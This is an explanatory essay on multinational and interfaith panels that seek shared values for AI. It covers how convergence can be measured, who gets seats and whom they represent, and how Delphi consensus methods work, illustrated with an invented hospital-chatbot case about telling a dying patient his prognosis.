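# Multinational Dialogue Panels and the Search for Shared AI Values Across Cultures and Religions

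## What these panels are and what it means to converge

In a multinational dialogue panel on AI values, a company, government, university or religious body asks people from several countries how artificial intelligence should behave. The members represent a wider population, profession, religious tradition or state. They rate, discuss or vote on proposals, often in several rounds, and usually produce a value statement, a written text on what AI systems or their makers should respect or aim for. Some conveners also hope that the views of members from different cultures and religions will move closer together, though a panel can finish its text without that happening.

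Giving an AI system values means shaping how it responds when several responses are possible and people care which one they get. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, a May 2026 post by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describes two stages in this process. A model first picks up ways of reasoning and choosing from vast amounts of human writing, and its developer then decides which of those patterns to reinforce. When the developer offers one product worldwide, those decisions affect many people who would have decided differently.

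Developers commonly train a model by having people compare its answers and then steering it towards the ones they prefer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the model takes on the preferences of that particular group of raters, and cites a 2023 finding that default answers are closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Consulting more people does not solve this, because autonomy, duty and family obligation mean very different things in different societies, as *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, reports that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people oppose accepting LGBT people. According to the paper, developers have no neutral position between following local majorities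 on such a question and overruling them.

### The steps of a panel

Methods vary a good deal, but most can be laid out as parts of one sequence:

1. The convener chooses participants.
2. Participants give their views by survey, rating, ranking or discussion.
3. The convener shows them the group's results.
4. Participants or drafters revise the proposals.
5. The panel or the convener adopts a text.
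6. A developer applies the text, for example in training a model or in testing its behaviour.
7. The convener asks again, about the text or about how the AI system now behaves.

Steps 3 and 7 create feedback loops, in which participants see the group's results, or what the convener did with their input, and respond again. Without these steps, the process is a consultation rather than a dialogue, though the convener may still learn a lot from it.

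OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that followed much of the sequence. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. Researchers and an AI model then looked for where the rankings differed from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and drafted changes to it. After internal review, the company adopted some changes, deferred others and decided against the rest.

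OpenAI describes no round in which participants saw one another's answers, and it acknowledged that it had not checked its final proposals with them. OpenAI does revise the Model Spec repeatedly in response to experience and public feedback. But if different people answer each time, a shift between rounds may come from the change in participants rather than from anyone changing their mind.

### Four kinds of outcome

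When a convener reports that a panel agreed, the word can cover several different results.

| Outcome | What it consists of | How a researcher could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on wording | All parties accept the same sentence, whatever each takes it to mean | Ask who accepts the text |
| Agreement on reasons | All parties support the sentence on the same grounds | Ask each party separately why it accepts the text |
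| Agreement on cases | All parties give the same judgement about what an AI system should do in a specific situation | Describe the situation and collect answers privately |
| Convergence | The groups disagree less than they did before | Measure the distance between them twice |

The political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, make a similar distinction between agreement on values, agreement on beliefs about what a policy would do, and agreement on which policy to choose. Their example is a disputed road through rainforest in northern Australia. One group of residents puts the local community's need for access first, believes that the road serves that need best, and therefore wants the road kept open. Someone who shares the group's value but doubts its belief about the road could reach the opposite conclusion. Similarly, members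 of an AI panel who agree on reasons may still disagree on cases because they differ about the facts.

An invented case shows how much the outcomes can differ. A hospital plans a chatbot for patients and relatives, and a panel approves the rule "The assistant must respect the dignity of every patient." A palliative care doctor on the panel accepts the rule, and so does a devout family whose father is dying on the ward. The family has asked the staff not to tell him that he is dying, but one night he asks the chatbot whether he is.

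The doctor takes dignity to mean a person's authority over his own life, and wants the chatbot to answer honestly or fetch someone who will. The family holds that their father's worth comes from God, that no illness can reduce it, and that honouring him means carrying the news on his behalf. They want the chatbot to comfort him and send him to his children. Both parties accepted the same sentence. Their reasons differ, their judgements on the case are opposed, and they are exactly as far apart as they were before the panel met. (Another devout family might well want him told. Religion does not settle the matter by itself.)

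Clinicians regularly meet versions of this conflict. *Real-world ethics in palliative care*, a review of 13 studies of what specialist staff report from practice, lists difficulties over truth-telling in ten of them, including cases where staff or families decided whether to withhold a diagnosis or prognosis. *To What Extent Does Clinically Assisted Nutrition and Hydration Have a Role* cites a Chinese study in which doctors and families made 97.2% of end-of-life decisions between them. That figure comes from one specialist centre's past records, so it is a poor guide to China as a whole, let alone to what the article calls "Eastern culture". According to *The dignity of terminally ill children in pediatric palliative care*, people in East Asian cultures may see deciding for a patient as protecting him, while others would see it as taking away his rights.

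Neighbouring countries can also mean different things by "dignity". Horn and Kerasidou (2016), in *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates*, compared public debate, policy and law in England and France. They found that in England dignity mostly meant respect for individual choice. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors there, links patients' dignity to their right to make their own decisions. In France, dignity mostly meant respect for humanity as a whole, which public authorities may defend even against the person concerned. The best-known French case involved Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism who earned his living by letting people throw him for sport. The authorities banned the practice in the name of human dignity, over his objections, and he lost his appeal to an international committee.

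Diplomats have deliberately used the looseness of the word "dignity". *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (McCrudden, 2008) traces how the word entered the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose drafters needed the consent of states with incompatible ideologies. McCrudden writes that "Everyone could agree that human dignity was central, but not why or how." The philosopher Jacques Maritain advised negotiators to agree on practices, such as a ban on torture, and to leave aside why torture is wrong. Where the text needed some foundation, "dignity" let each party supply its own.

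McCrudden still finds a minimum core of meaning in the word's various uses: every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect that worth, and the state exists for the sake of the individual. This core rules out doctrines of racial inferiority, for instance. It also gives the doctor and the family some common ground, since neither would let the chatbot tell the father that he is a burden and the hospital needs his bed. They disagree about cases that the core leaves open.

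People can also agree on a case while disagreeing about the reasons, which is the basis of Maritain's advice. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's observation that ethicists with conflicting principles often reach the same practical verdicts. They caution, importantly for multinational panels, that MacIntyre was mainly describing Western ethicists, whose differences are trivial compared with some of the deeper divisions in the world.

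### Why a signed statement does not show convergence

Signatures on a joint text establish agreement on wording. Several things could produce them without anybody having moved.

People who sign a joint statement may have agreed before they met. Olah (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported at the Vatican in May 2026 that the religious and cultural leaders who had spoken with the company all believed the arrival of AI "must go well". It is hard to imagine a religious leader who held the opposite view beforehand, so this shared belief, even if sincere, may not show what the conversations changed.

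Dissenters may have stayed away or never been invited. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that religious leaders met AI companies in New York in spring 2026 for the Faith-AI Covenant roundtable. People who attend such a meeting have at least decided that talking to the companies is worthwhile. The format can also filter out members of faiths that do not see themselves primarily as systems of ethics, since they may find little to sign in a statement of moral principles. In ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane warns that treating religion as a source of extractable moral principles distorts such faiths and favours scriptural traditions, in practice the Abrahamic ones.

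Participants may also converge because of social pressure. According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, some democratic theorists complain that consensus procedures disallow dissent and so hide informal oppression. A participant who depends on the convener for money or standing may sign a text they would reject in a private ballot.

Vagueness is probably the hardest of these problems to avoid, because conveners have good reasons to choose broad words. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 research articles, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) observe that hundreds of AI guidelines exist and that these too often describe values in vague language. Developers must then interpret the words, and may do so inconsistently. Rules written specifically for AI systems have the same weakness. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs models to "generally fulfill requests from any point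 on the opinion spectrum", and OpenAI concedes that readers could interpret this in many ways and so rank the same answers differently.

Conveners sometimes use "convergence" to mean only overlap. Globethics' *AI as a Global Common Good* (2026) announces a half-hour session with religious and industry figures in Geneva in July 2026, intended to examine "areas of convergence" and identify shared principles. It mentions no measurement of the speakers' views before or after. A session without such measurement can usefully identify where speakers agree, but it cannot show that their agreement grew.

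### What a fair test needs

Convergence is a change over time, so testing for it takes at least two measurements. Niemeyer and Dryzek argue in *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007) that researchers can study the results of deliberation empirically by tracing changes in preferences to the underlying values and judgements.

Suppose two groups rate the statement "The chatbot should tell a patient that he is dying if he asks" from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Before the panel, one group averages 6 and the other 2. Afterwards they average 5 and 3, so the gap between them has shrunk from 4 points to 2. If both groups had instead moved up a point, to 7 and 3, the panel would have changed their opinions without bringing them closer together.

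The panel may not have caused all of the fall from 4 to 2. A news story may have changed everyone's views in the meantime, and people whose first answers were extreme partly by chance tend to give milder ones the second time. To account for both, researchers can put the same questions on the same dates to a comparison group of similar people, ideally assigned by lot, who don't join the panel. If the distance among them falls from 4 to 3, the estimated effect of the panel is (4 − 2) − (4 − 3) = 1 point, half of the panel's 2-point fall.

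The participants must also disagree at the start. Groups that begin at 5.5 and 5 have almost no distance to close, and high agreement at the end would mostly reflect who was selected. One of OpenAI's main results is that participants' rankings matched an AI model's application of the Model Spec about 80% of the time, with the gaps concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This is not evidence of convergence, because it compares the participants with a document at a single moment and does not measure how far they agreed with one another. OpenAI left disagreement within the crowd to future research.

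Researchers also need to keep track of people who leave, since the average distance will shrink if the firmest dissenters drop out between rounds. And they should ask about some cases that the panel never discussed, because participants may have learned the group's answer to one question without changing how they judge the next.

### Compromise, majority rule and averaging

A panel can reach a decision without convergence, and often it will have to. The doctor and the family might agree that the chatbot will pass every question about prognosis to a nurse, a compromise that both accept but neither thinks best. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe John Rawls's objection that arrangements based on what each side finds expedient are likely to break down when the balance of power shifts. Rawls preferred an overlapping consensus, in which each party supports shared principles from its own moral outlook.

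Majority rule doesn't change opinions. If 70 of 100 panellists vote for telling the patient, the hospital has a rule, but the other 30 still think it is wrong.

Averaging people's views does not require them to meet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". ABC News contrasts his remark with warnings that traditions often contradict one another. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that training on average preferences smooths over legitimate differences between groups. In the hospital case, the midpoint between telling the father and not telling him might be a heavy hint, which the doctor and the family would both reject. Introducing CoVal, a set of scoring criteria drawn from participants' views, OpenAI also cautions that scores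 depend on the population and on how answers are combined.

A measure of distance would also miss what Dryzek and Niemeyer call "meta-consensus", where people continue to disagree but accept, for example, that the other side's values are legitimate. The doctor might first take the family's silence for deceit, then come to see it as a form of care, and still want the father told. Her answer on the 1-to-7 scale would not change, so a researcher interested in this kind of movement has to ask about it separately.

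## Who sits on the panel and for whom they speak

Suppose the hospital with the chatbot wants a panel to write its rule on telling patients their prognosis. The hospital could choose patients and relatives by lot, appoint specialists in palliative care, ask health ministries to send delegates, or invite clergy. Each choice would give the rule a different kind of authority and leave out some of the people who will use the chatbot.

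### Four ways to fill the seats

Drawing members of the public at random gives everyone a known chance of selection. The convener can then estimate what the whole population thinks, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 people, but about 14 points for a subgroup of 50. Many conveners use quotas instead, recruiting volunteers until the panel matches the population's shares of groups such as women, young adults and rural residents. This is cheaper, but it matches the population only on the traits the convener chose, so a panel with the right mix of ages may still have too many people who enjoy answering questions about AI.

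Nobody elected these members, so their authority rests on the claim that other ordinary people, given the same information, would probably have said something similar. Deliberative polls, including the forums on AI that Stanford researchers have run, depend on this claim. It is weakest for small groups. Jews make up about 0.2% of the world's population, according to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025). A random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would include two Jews on average, and roughly one such sample in seven would include none. Conveners can recruit extra members from small groups and give each of their answers less weight in the totals, but someone first has to decide which groups get extra members.

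Experts give a panel's result the authority of their knowledge. The UN's independent panel on AI provides this kind of authority, and it reported just before governments met in Geneva in July 2026 (Hossain, 2026, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*). But expertise settles questions of fact better than questions of value. A palliative care specialist may know how patients usually react to a prognosis, but she can't tell from her training whether the father or his family should control the news.

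Expert seats also tend to go to people whose work other experts can read. In a 2021 overview of AI ethics, Emre Kazim and colleagues concede that the main debate is Western European and North American, at least as it appears to people who read the English-language literature. The G20 Interfaith Forum quotes their overview in *The Faith Dimension*, an appendix on religious work on AI.

State delegates bring the authority of their governments, which can turn an agreed text into law. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). It was the first forum on the subject open to all states under a mandate from the UN General Assembly.

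A delegate presents the government's position, and citizens who disagree with it have no seat. EJIL: Talk! points out that the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The omission does not show that people in developing countries care less about their rights. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the joint statement did not reflect the emphasis of even all the governments behind it.

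Seating by state also leaves out people whose state most governments do not recognise. In a recent case outside AI, Taiwan's government said that Kenya, under pressure from China, had revoked Taiwanese scientists' visas (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says its delegates have been barred from ocean conference in Kenya*, 2026).

Some bodies count seats by region. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* that the continent's members include Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, as co-chair. Eight seats give Africa a presence, but the number alone doesn't show which Africans the members can speak for.

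Leaders of religious bodies have moral standing with believers and can bring a text to congregations that no company or ministry would reach, but their seats also raise the hardest questions about representation.

### Speaking for a religion

A bishop on a panel may be there to explain what his church teaches or to report what its members think. Where clergy and members disagree, he cannot do both with the same answer. A convener who wants the teaching need not worry much about the disagreement, since a church may well hold that its doctrine does not depend on majority opinion. But the convener should not then present the bishop's answer as what more than a billion Catholics believe.

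*Clergy-lay political (mis)alignment in 2019–2020* (Roso and Chaves, 2023) compared the politics of American clergy and their congregations, using a national survey of 846 leaders of Christian congregations. Among leaders of mostly white evangelical churches, 74% said their politics were close to those of most of their congregants, as did 70% of Black Protestant leaders. Only 33% of clergy in mainline Protestant churches (older and generally more liberal denominations) and 28% of Catholic priests said so. In both groups, 53% described themselves as more liberal than their congregants.

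Clergy and churchgoers also voted differently. In the 2016 presidential election, 49% of regular churchgoers in Catholic and mainline churches who reported their vote chose Donald Trump, compared with 24% of the priests and 16% of the mainline clergy. PRRI, an American research institute, found a similar gap in party affiliation, where 49% of mainline clergy identified as Democrats while about one in four white mainline churchgoers did.

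This evidence covers only party politics in one country, and people who vote differently may still agree that a chatbot should not lie to a dying man. The survey also reached too few Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist leaders for reliable estimates. The results also depend on the measure used. Roso and Chaves cite earlier research by Malina and Hersh that found Catholic priests and lay Catholics both about evenly split in party registration. Still, the figures rule out a general assumption that clergy mirror their members, because the match varies a great deal even among churches in the same country.

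Clergy also differ in the issues they raise. Roso, Chaves and Keskintürk (2024), in *Clergy Political Actions and Agendas*, found that American evangelical clergy focus almost exclusively on moral reform, particularly abortion. If such leaders set a panel's agenda, the panel might spend little time on AI surveillance at work, even if their congregations worry about it.

Many traditions have nobody who can speak for the whole. Pope Leo XIV has issued an encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, about AI, but Sunni Islam and Hinduism have no office equivalent to the Pope's. The G20 Interfaith Forum's appendix shows the effect. All 14 entries in its opening list of faith bodies are Christian, from the Vatican to the Southern Baptist Convention, and most of them have an assembly or office that can adopt a text.

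For Islam, the appendix later lists a Malaysian government framework, an event in Baku, a forum in Abu Dhabi and several individual academics. For Buddhism, it lists an institute, an initiative and some research papers. A convener who worked from the list would find the churches first, but it is poor evidence of how much thought each religion has given to AI, because the compilers may have missed a good deal of work in other languages.

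People without a religion are easy to overlook because they seldom have an institution that organizers can contact. Pew Research Center counts 1.9 billion of them, 24.2% of the world's population and more than all Hindus and Buddhists together. A humanist society could take a seat on their behalf, but about two-thirds of them live in China, and a secular philosopher from London may have little in common with a retired factory worker in Wuhan.

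Broad categories can hide religious minorities. Pew's "other religions" category groups Baha'is, Daoists, Jains, Shintoists, Sikhs, Wiccans and Zoroastrians together at 2.2%, and a convener with one seat left for "others" has to pick among them. Many large religious bodies reserve their senior posts for men, so a panel of their leaders will include few women. It will also include few former believers, although they are numerous. Pew estimates that among adults under 55, 3.2 people have left religion altogether for every one who joined after growing up without it.

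### How the seating rule can decide a vote

Even with willing and faithful representatives, the result depends on how the convener divides the seats. Suppose there are three drafts of a rule for AI systems, and all Christians prefer draft A, all Muslims and all unaffiliated people prefer draft B, and everyone else prefers draft C. These preferences are invented, and no religion really votes as a bloc, but the group sizes are real.

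The convener could give each of Pew's seven religious categories one seat, or divide 100 seats among them by share of the world's population. A third option is to give each of 201 countries and territories one seat, whose holder would vote with the majority group there. Pew Research Center's *The number of Christian-majority countries fell between 2010 and 2020* lists 120 places with Christian majorities, 53 with Muslim, 10 with unaffiliated, 7 with Buddhist, 2 with Hindu, 1 with Jewish and 1 with a majority from other religions. The remaining seven have no majority group, so their seat holders would abstain.

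| Seating rule | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seat per category (7 seats) | 1 | 2 | 4 | C |
| Seats by population (100 seats) | 29 | 50 | 21 | B |
| Seats by country (201 seats) | 120 | 63 | 11 | A |

Each draft wins under one of the seating rules, although nobody has changed their mind. With one seat per category, Draft C wins with the support of groups that make up about 21% of humanity. With seats by country, Christians control 60% of the votes despite being 29% of the world's people, because they form majorities in many countries of all sizes, while Hindus, at 15%, control only the votes of India and Nepal. Seats by population look fairest to individuals, but Jews, at 0.2% of the world's people, would get no seats on a panel of 100 after rounding.

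An interfaith panel might easily leave out the unaffiliated, which changes the result again. If the convener divides the 100 population seats among religious people only, A gets 38, B gets 34 and C gets 28, so A wins instead of B.

A real national seat would also hide the country's minority. New Zealand's population is 51% unaffiliated and China's is 90%, yet each would cast one undivided vote for B. A convener can rely less on the totals by looking for bridging statements, which have support within each of the opposed groups. But a very small group may then be able to block a text that nearly everyone else wants.

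### Whether religions are the right units

Webb Keane's warning against extracting moral principles from religions would apply even if every religion had a fair share of the seats. Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, reports that Keane criticizes the conventional idea of religion as a "rule book". Keane says scholars have argued for decades that one cannot separate a religion's principles from the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways in which people live it. Gill (2025), in *Book review*, finds the same theme, that moral decisions always depend on their context, in Keane's *Animals, Robots, Gods*, which draws partly on fieldwork in Indonesia.

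When a father is in hospital, his family may express its duty to him through visits, prayers, food and an understanding of who speaks to whom. If a panel asks the family what their faith teaches about truth-telling, they may have no rule to offer, while a scholar of scripture will have one ready. The draft then includes the scholar's rule but leaves out the family's practice, so the panel comes to favour scriptural faiths.

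Keane's point about written rules seems stronger than his point that the favoured faiths are the Abrahamic ones (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). Many Buddhist monks live under detailed written codes, and Sikhs revere a scripture as their Guru. A request for principles would suit scholars from those traditions too, and would do little for the many Christians and Muslims whose religion is mostly practice.

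Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religious studies, questions the list of religions itself. *The Invention of World Religions*, her 2005 study of modern European thought, treats the idea of "world religions" as a particular ideology and a logic of classification. She told Fauria that before European scholars arrived, people who practised what Europeans came to call Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions. The historian of religion Jonathan Z. Smith similarly wrote in 1982 that Western man has had "only the last few centuries in which to imagine religion". On this view, a seat marked "Hindu" assumes a single tradition with clear boundaries, and it will probably go to someone comfortable with that description.

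The question put to a panel may also have a religious history. *Religion, the constitutional tradition, and AI alignment* (Su, 2026) argues that the problem of making a powerful AI reliably good has the same structure as older problems in Christian theology about binding a powerful being. If so, a panel could start from a Christian framing whoever its members are. People from other traditions can still take up the question in their own terms. Su mentions a workshop where the ideal superintelligent AI was described as a bodhisattva, a being of boundless wisdom acting only for the welfare of others.

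A convener can reasonably reply that it needs some categories. Without the label "Christian", nobody could point out that all 14 bodies on a list are Christian. The origin of a label also doesn't settle whether it is useful now. Hundreds of millions of people call themselves Hindus or Buddhists, and Masuzawa herself says that the whole world seems to have accepted religion as a way of classifying people.

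The convener can change when it applies the categories. It can first ask members to describe their commitments in their own words, let them name more than one tradition or none, and sort the answers afterwards to see who is missing. Pew Research Center also sorts people's answers afterwards, but it does so to count people, so it places each person in one of seven categories. It would count a woman in Osaka who says she has no religion as "unaffiliated", even if she tends a family altar. An open question about what she does and why could bring the altar to the panel's attention.

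Self-description addresses Masuzawa's concern better than Keane's, because a family whose ethics lies in what it does may still describe itself poorly on a form. Asking the family what they would want the chatbot to do for their father will probably reveal more than asking them for a principle. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that AI will mix traditions together until their defining features disappear. That could still happen after the panel has finished, however carefully its members were chosen.

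### Who can actually take part

Some people who are nominally included never get to attend. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (Richardson, 2026), written by the G20 Interfaith Forum's director of communications, reports that African representatives at the Geneva dialogue complained that high visa refusal rates keep African experts out of global discussions. They proposed ideas such as "AI passports" to secure access. The meeting was also open only to people the organisers had reviewed beforehand.

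Visitors from most African countries need a Schengen visa to enter Switzerland. The European Commission (2025) reports that Schengen states refused 14.8% of visa applications worldwide in 2024. Africanews (2025) reports refusal rates of 45% to 63% for Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, Senegal, Nigeria and Ghana. The Outlier gives rates of 45.3% for Nigerians, 5.6% for South Africans and 4% for applicants from the United States. The worldwide rate did not change in 2025, but VisasNews reports sharp increases in several African countries, including Senegal, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

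At those rates, a convener who invited ten Nigerians and ten Americans would expect to lose four or five of the Nigerians and probably none of the Americans, who don't need a visa for short visits. This overstates the problem for a UN meeting, because the rates include tourists and family visitors, and an official invitation presumably helps. Richardson doesn't count the experts who missed Geneva. But refused applicants also lose the €90 fee, and refusal rates leave out anyone who may have decided not to apply because they expected a refusal.

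Other meetings have had the same trouble. NewsGhana's *Visa Denials Shut Out African Delegates From Bonn Climate Talks* reports that African civil society groups blamed visa denials for the absence of negotiators and observers. The UN dialogue moves to New York in May 2027, where delegates may also struggle to get visas. *The Great UN Guest-List Purge* (Bociurkiw, 2026) describes how US consulates denied visas to African ministers, delegates and speakers before the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Uganda's delegation, usually 30 to 50 officials, shrank to five.

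Holding the panel online removes the need for visas and air fares, but it can exclude people in other ways. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Geneva meeting that billions of people cannot access AI at all (allAfrica, 2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same meeting that AI had reached 27% of people in the Global North and 15% in the Global South. A company that recruits panellists from its own users therefore starts with an unrepresentative pool.

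Language further limits who can take part, as it did when OpenAI required participants to read English. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website is available in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, but not in Hindi, Bengali or Swahili.

These filters also affect which version of a religion a panel hears. A cleric who speaks English, can pay for a flight and holds a passport that border officials trust is likely to come from a large, well-funded body. Written submissions cost less than travel, and the Geneva dialogue received more than 150 of them, but they tend to suit large, well-funded organisations that already produce documents and have staff with time to comment. To hear from a village congregation, a convener would probably have to send an interpreter there and pay people for their time.

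## Repeated anonymous rating: the Delphi method

A panel can work entirely by questionnaire, so its members don't need visas or flights. The best-known such procedure is the Delphi method, in which panellists rate proposals privately, see a summary of the group's ratings, and then rate the proposals again. According to a report by Sackman, the method began in the late 1940s at RAND, an American research organisation, as a way to collect expert opinion. Health researchers now use it mainly to look for consensus.

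On questions of value, the main attraction of the Delphi method is that panellists don't know who gave which rating, so a junior chaplain can contradict a bishop without embarrassing either of them. But panellists learn what the majority thinks, and this may affect their answers even when they hear no new argument.

### From an open question to a stopping rule

Suppose the hospital with the chatbot recruits twelve panellists from several religious traditions. Its researchers first ask an open question, such as what the chatbot should do when a patient asks whether he is dying. They sort the replies into a list of short statements and merge the duplicates. This gives them a good deal of power, because they decide whether "never lie to a patient" and "tell the truth gently" are one statement or two. Readers often cannot check such decisions. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi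 studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 62% did not report how the researchers analysed open answers.

Each panellist then rates every statement in private, say from 1 (reject) to 9 (fully accept). The researchers send back a summary of the group's ratings, usually next to the panellist's own earlier rating and sometimes with anonymous comments. The panellist can then keep or change the rating. Most studies run for two or three rounds, as Niederberger and Spranger (2020) found in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*.

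The researchers also need a stopping rule. They can fix the number of rounds, stop when enough statements reach consensus, or stop when ratings change little between rounds. If they choose the rule after seeing the results, they can end the study at the round whose results they prefer.

### Measuring consensus

The most common measure is percentage agreement, the share of panellists whose rating falls within a range the researchers count as agreement, such as 7 to 9. Schifano and Niederberger found that 81% of studies defined consensus this way. Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus in the Delphi method*, cite reviews in which the share of panellists required for consensus ranged from 50% to 97%, with a median of 75%.

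Other studies use the median and the interquartile range. The median is the middle rating when all ratings are in order. The interquartile range is the distance between the lower and upper quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the ratings. A small range means that these ratings are close together.

Kendall's W measures agreement when panellists rank items instead of rating them. If m panellists rank n items without ties, the researchers add up the ranks that each item received. They then take the difference between each total and the average total, square the differences and add them to get S. The formula is:

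W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if all the items receive the same total. Suppose nine of the hospital's panellists rank honesty first, comfort second and privacy third, while the other three choose the opposite order. The totals are 18, 24 and 30, so S is 36 + 0 + 36 = 72 and W is (12 × 72) / (144 × 24) = 0.25. This indicates weak agreement across the panel, even though the members of each group agree perfectly with one another.

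*Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* (von der Gracht, 2012) counted 15 types of measure for consensus or stability and found that some researchers had misapplied the statistical tests. Even when applied correctly, two reasonable measures can give opposite results.

Suppose nine of the twelve panellists rate the principle "The chatbot must answer truthfully" at 8, and the other three, all from one tradition, rate it 3. Agreement is 9 out of 12, or exactly 75%, so the principle passes a 75% rule. To find the interquartile range, the researchers can split the ordered ratings into two halves and take the median of each. The lower half is 3, 3, 3, 8, 8, 8, with a median of 5.5, and the upper half is all 8s. The range is therefore 8 − 5.5 = 2.5, and the principle fails a rule that requires 1 or less. (Software that defines quartiles differently may give another figure for the same ratings.)

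| | All 12 panellists | The 9 others | The 3 from one tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated it 7 to 9 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Interquartile range | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The principle fails the stricter rule here only because the tradition has three seats. If it had two and the other ten panellists all chose 8, agreement would be 83% and the interquartile range 0, so the principle would pass both rules even though everyone from that tradition rejected it. The researchers therefore have to report results by group, whichever measure they use. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes medical trials should measure, similarly warns that pooled feedback hides differences between groups and that the result then depends on the panel's mix.

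Reporting results by group is difficult when the groups are small. Schifano and Niederberger cite advice to analyse subgroups when each has 15 to 20 members. Three people are a poor guide to what others in their tradition think, and publishing that all three gave a rating of 3 reveals how each of them voted. A convener who wants both anonymity and useful group results has to recruit more people from small traditions.

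### Consensus and stability

Consensus is how close the ratings are within one round, and stability is how little they change between rounds. If the hospital's panel gives nine 8s and three 3s two rounds in a row, its disagreement is stable and a third round would probably change little. If agreement rises from 60% to 76%, the principle has passed the 75% rule, but the ratings may not have settled yet.

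Stable group results can also hide many changes in individual ratings. If two panellists swap ratings, the median and the interquartile range stay the same. To detect such changes, researchers have to link each person's answers across rounds, which they can do with code numbers instead of names.

### The AI ethics study that found no consensus

Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) ran a three-stage Delphi study from October 2019 to October 2020, reported in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*. They wanted experts to identify the most pressing issues and say which remedies should come first. They approached 231 experts from a list of 1,200. Most of those approached were European by origin or affiliation. The three rounds produced 41, 26 and 43 usable responses.

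In the first round, respondents answered open questions. They most often named lack of transparency (19 times), followed by lack of privacy and by bias and discrimination (17 each). In the second round, they rated the issues, and rated 52 possible remedies for desirability, feasibility and probability. In the third, they chose up to three priorities from the 15 highest-scoring remedies.

No clear consensus emerged, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The most popular choice, methods for systematically testing AI systems, received 16 votes from 43 respondents. Even its supporters disagreed about who should do the work, suggesting "global experts", "Europe", "industries" and an "AI coalition". None of the last 15 choices was a legislative remedy.

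Stahl and colleagues suggest that "AI" may be too broad a concept for experts to agree on remedies, and that the issues depend too heavily on one another to treat separately. Both explanations are plausible, but the questions may also have contributed. Respondents could choose at most three of the 15 remedies, so votes would have scattered even among people with similar values who approved of all 15. The experts broadly recognised the same ethical concerns and disagreed mostly about priorities and who should act.

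The study also can't show whether anyone's views changed, because the rounds collected different kinds of answers and the conditions of ethical approval prevented the researchers from tracking individuals. At least 17 of the third-round respondents had given no usable answers in the second. The ranking of remedies is now mainly of historical interest, since the last round closed two years before ChatGPT appeared.

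### AI in spiritual care

An international team led by a researcher in Zurich used a more exact consensus rule and found much more agreement. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (Winiger, 2026) describes the team's two-round study on the use of AI by hospital chaplains and others who provide spiritual care. The team invited 149 experts, including chaplains, managers, academics and specialists in the ethics and theology of technology. Of these, 102 completed the first round and 83 completed the second, which had 213 items.

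Panellists rated most statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A statement reached strong agreement if at least 80% agreed, the median was 3 or 4 and the interquartile range was no more than 1. Agreement of 60% to 79% counted as moderate. The team applied the same thresholds to disagreement and excluded "do not know" answers.

| Statement, paraphrased | Agreed | Result |
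|---|---|---|
| The use of AI must rest on evidence of safety and effectiveness | 100% | Strong agreement |
| AI's role in ethical and moral decisions must be limited | 96.3% | Strong agreement |
| AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals | 86.8% | Strong agreement |
| Replacing human presence with AI undermines the sacred side of care | 86.3% | Strong agreement |
| AI raises theological concerns, for example about human uniqueness | 68.4% | Moderate agreement |
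| Rituals and sacraments performed by AI are invalid or inappropriate | 70.8% | No consensus |
| Moral decisions should rest with religious authorities | 40.8% | No consensus |

More panellists agreed that AI rituals are invalid or inappropriate than agreed that AI raises theological concerns. However, only the statement about theological concerns counts as consensus, because ratings of the statement about rituals were more spread out, with an interquartile range of 2.

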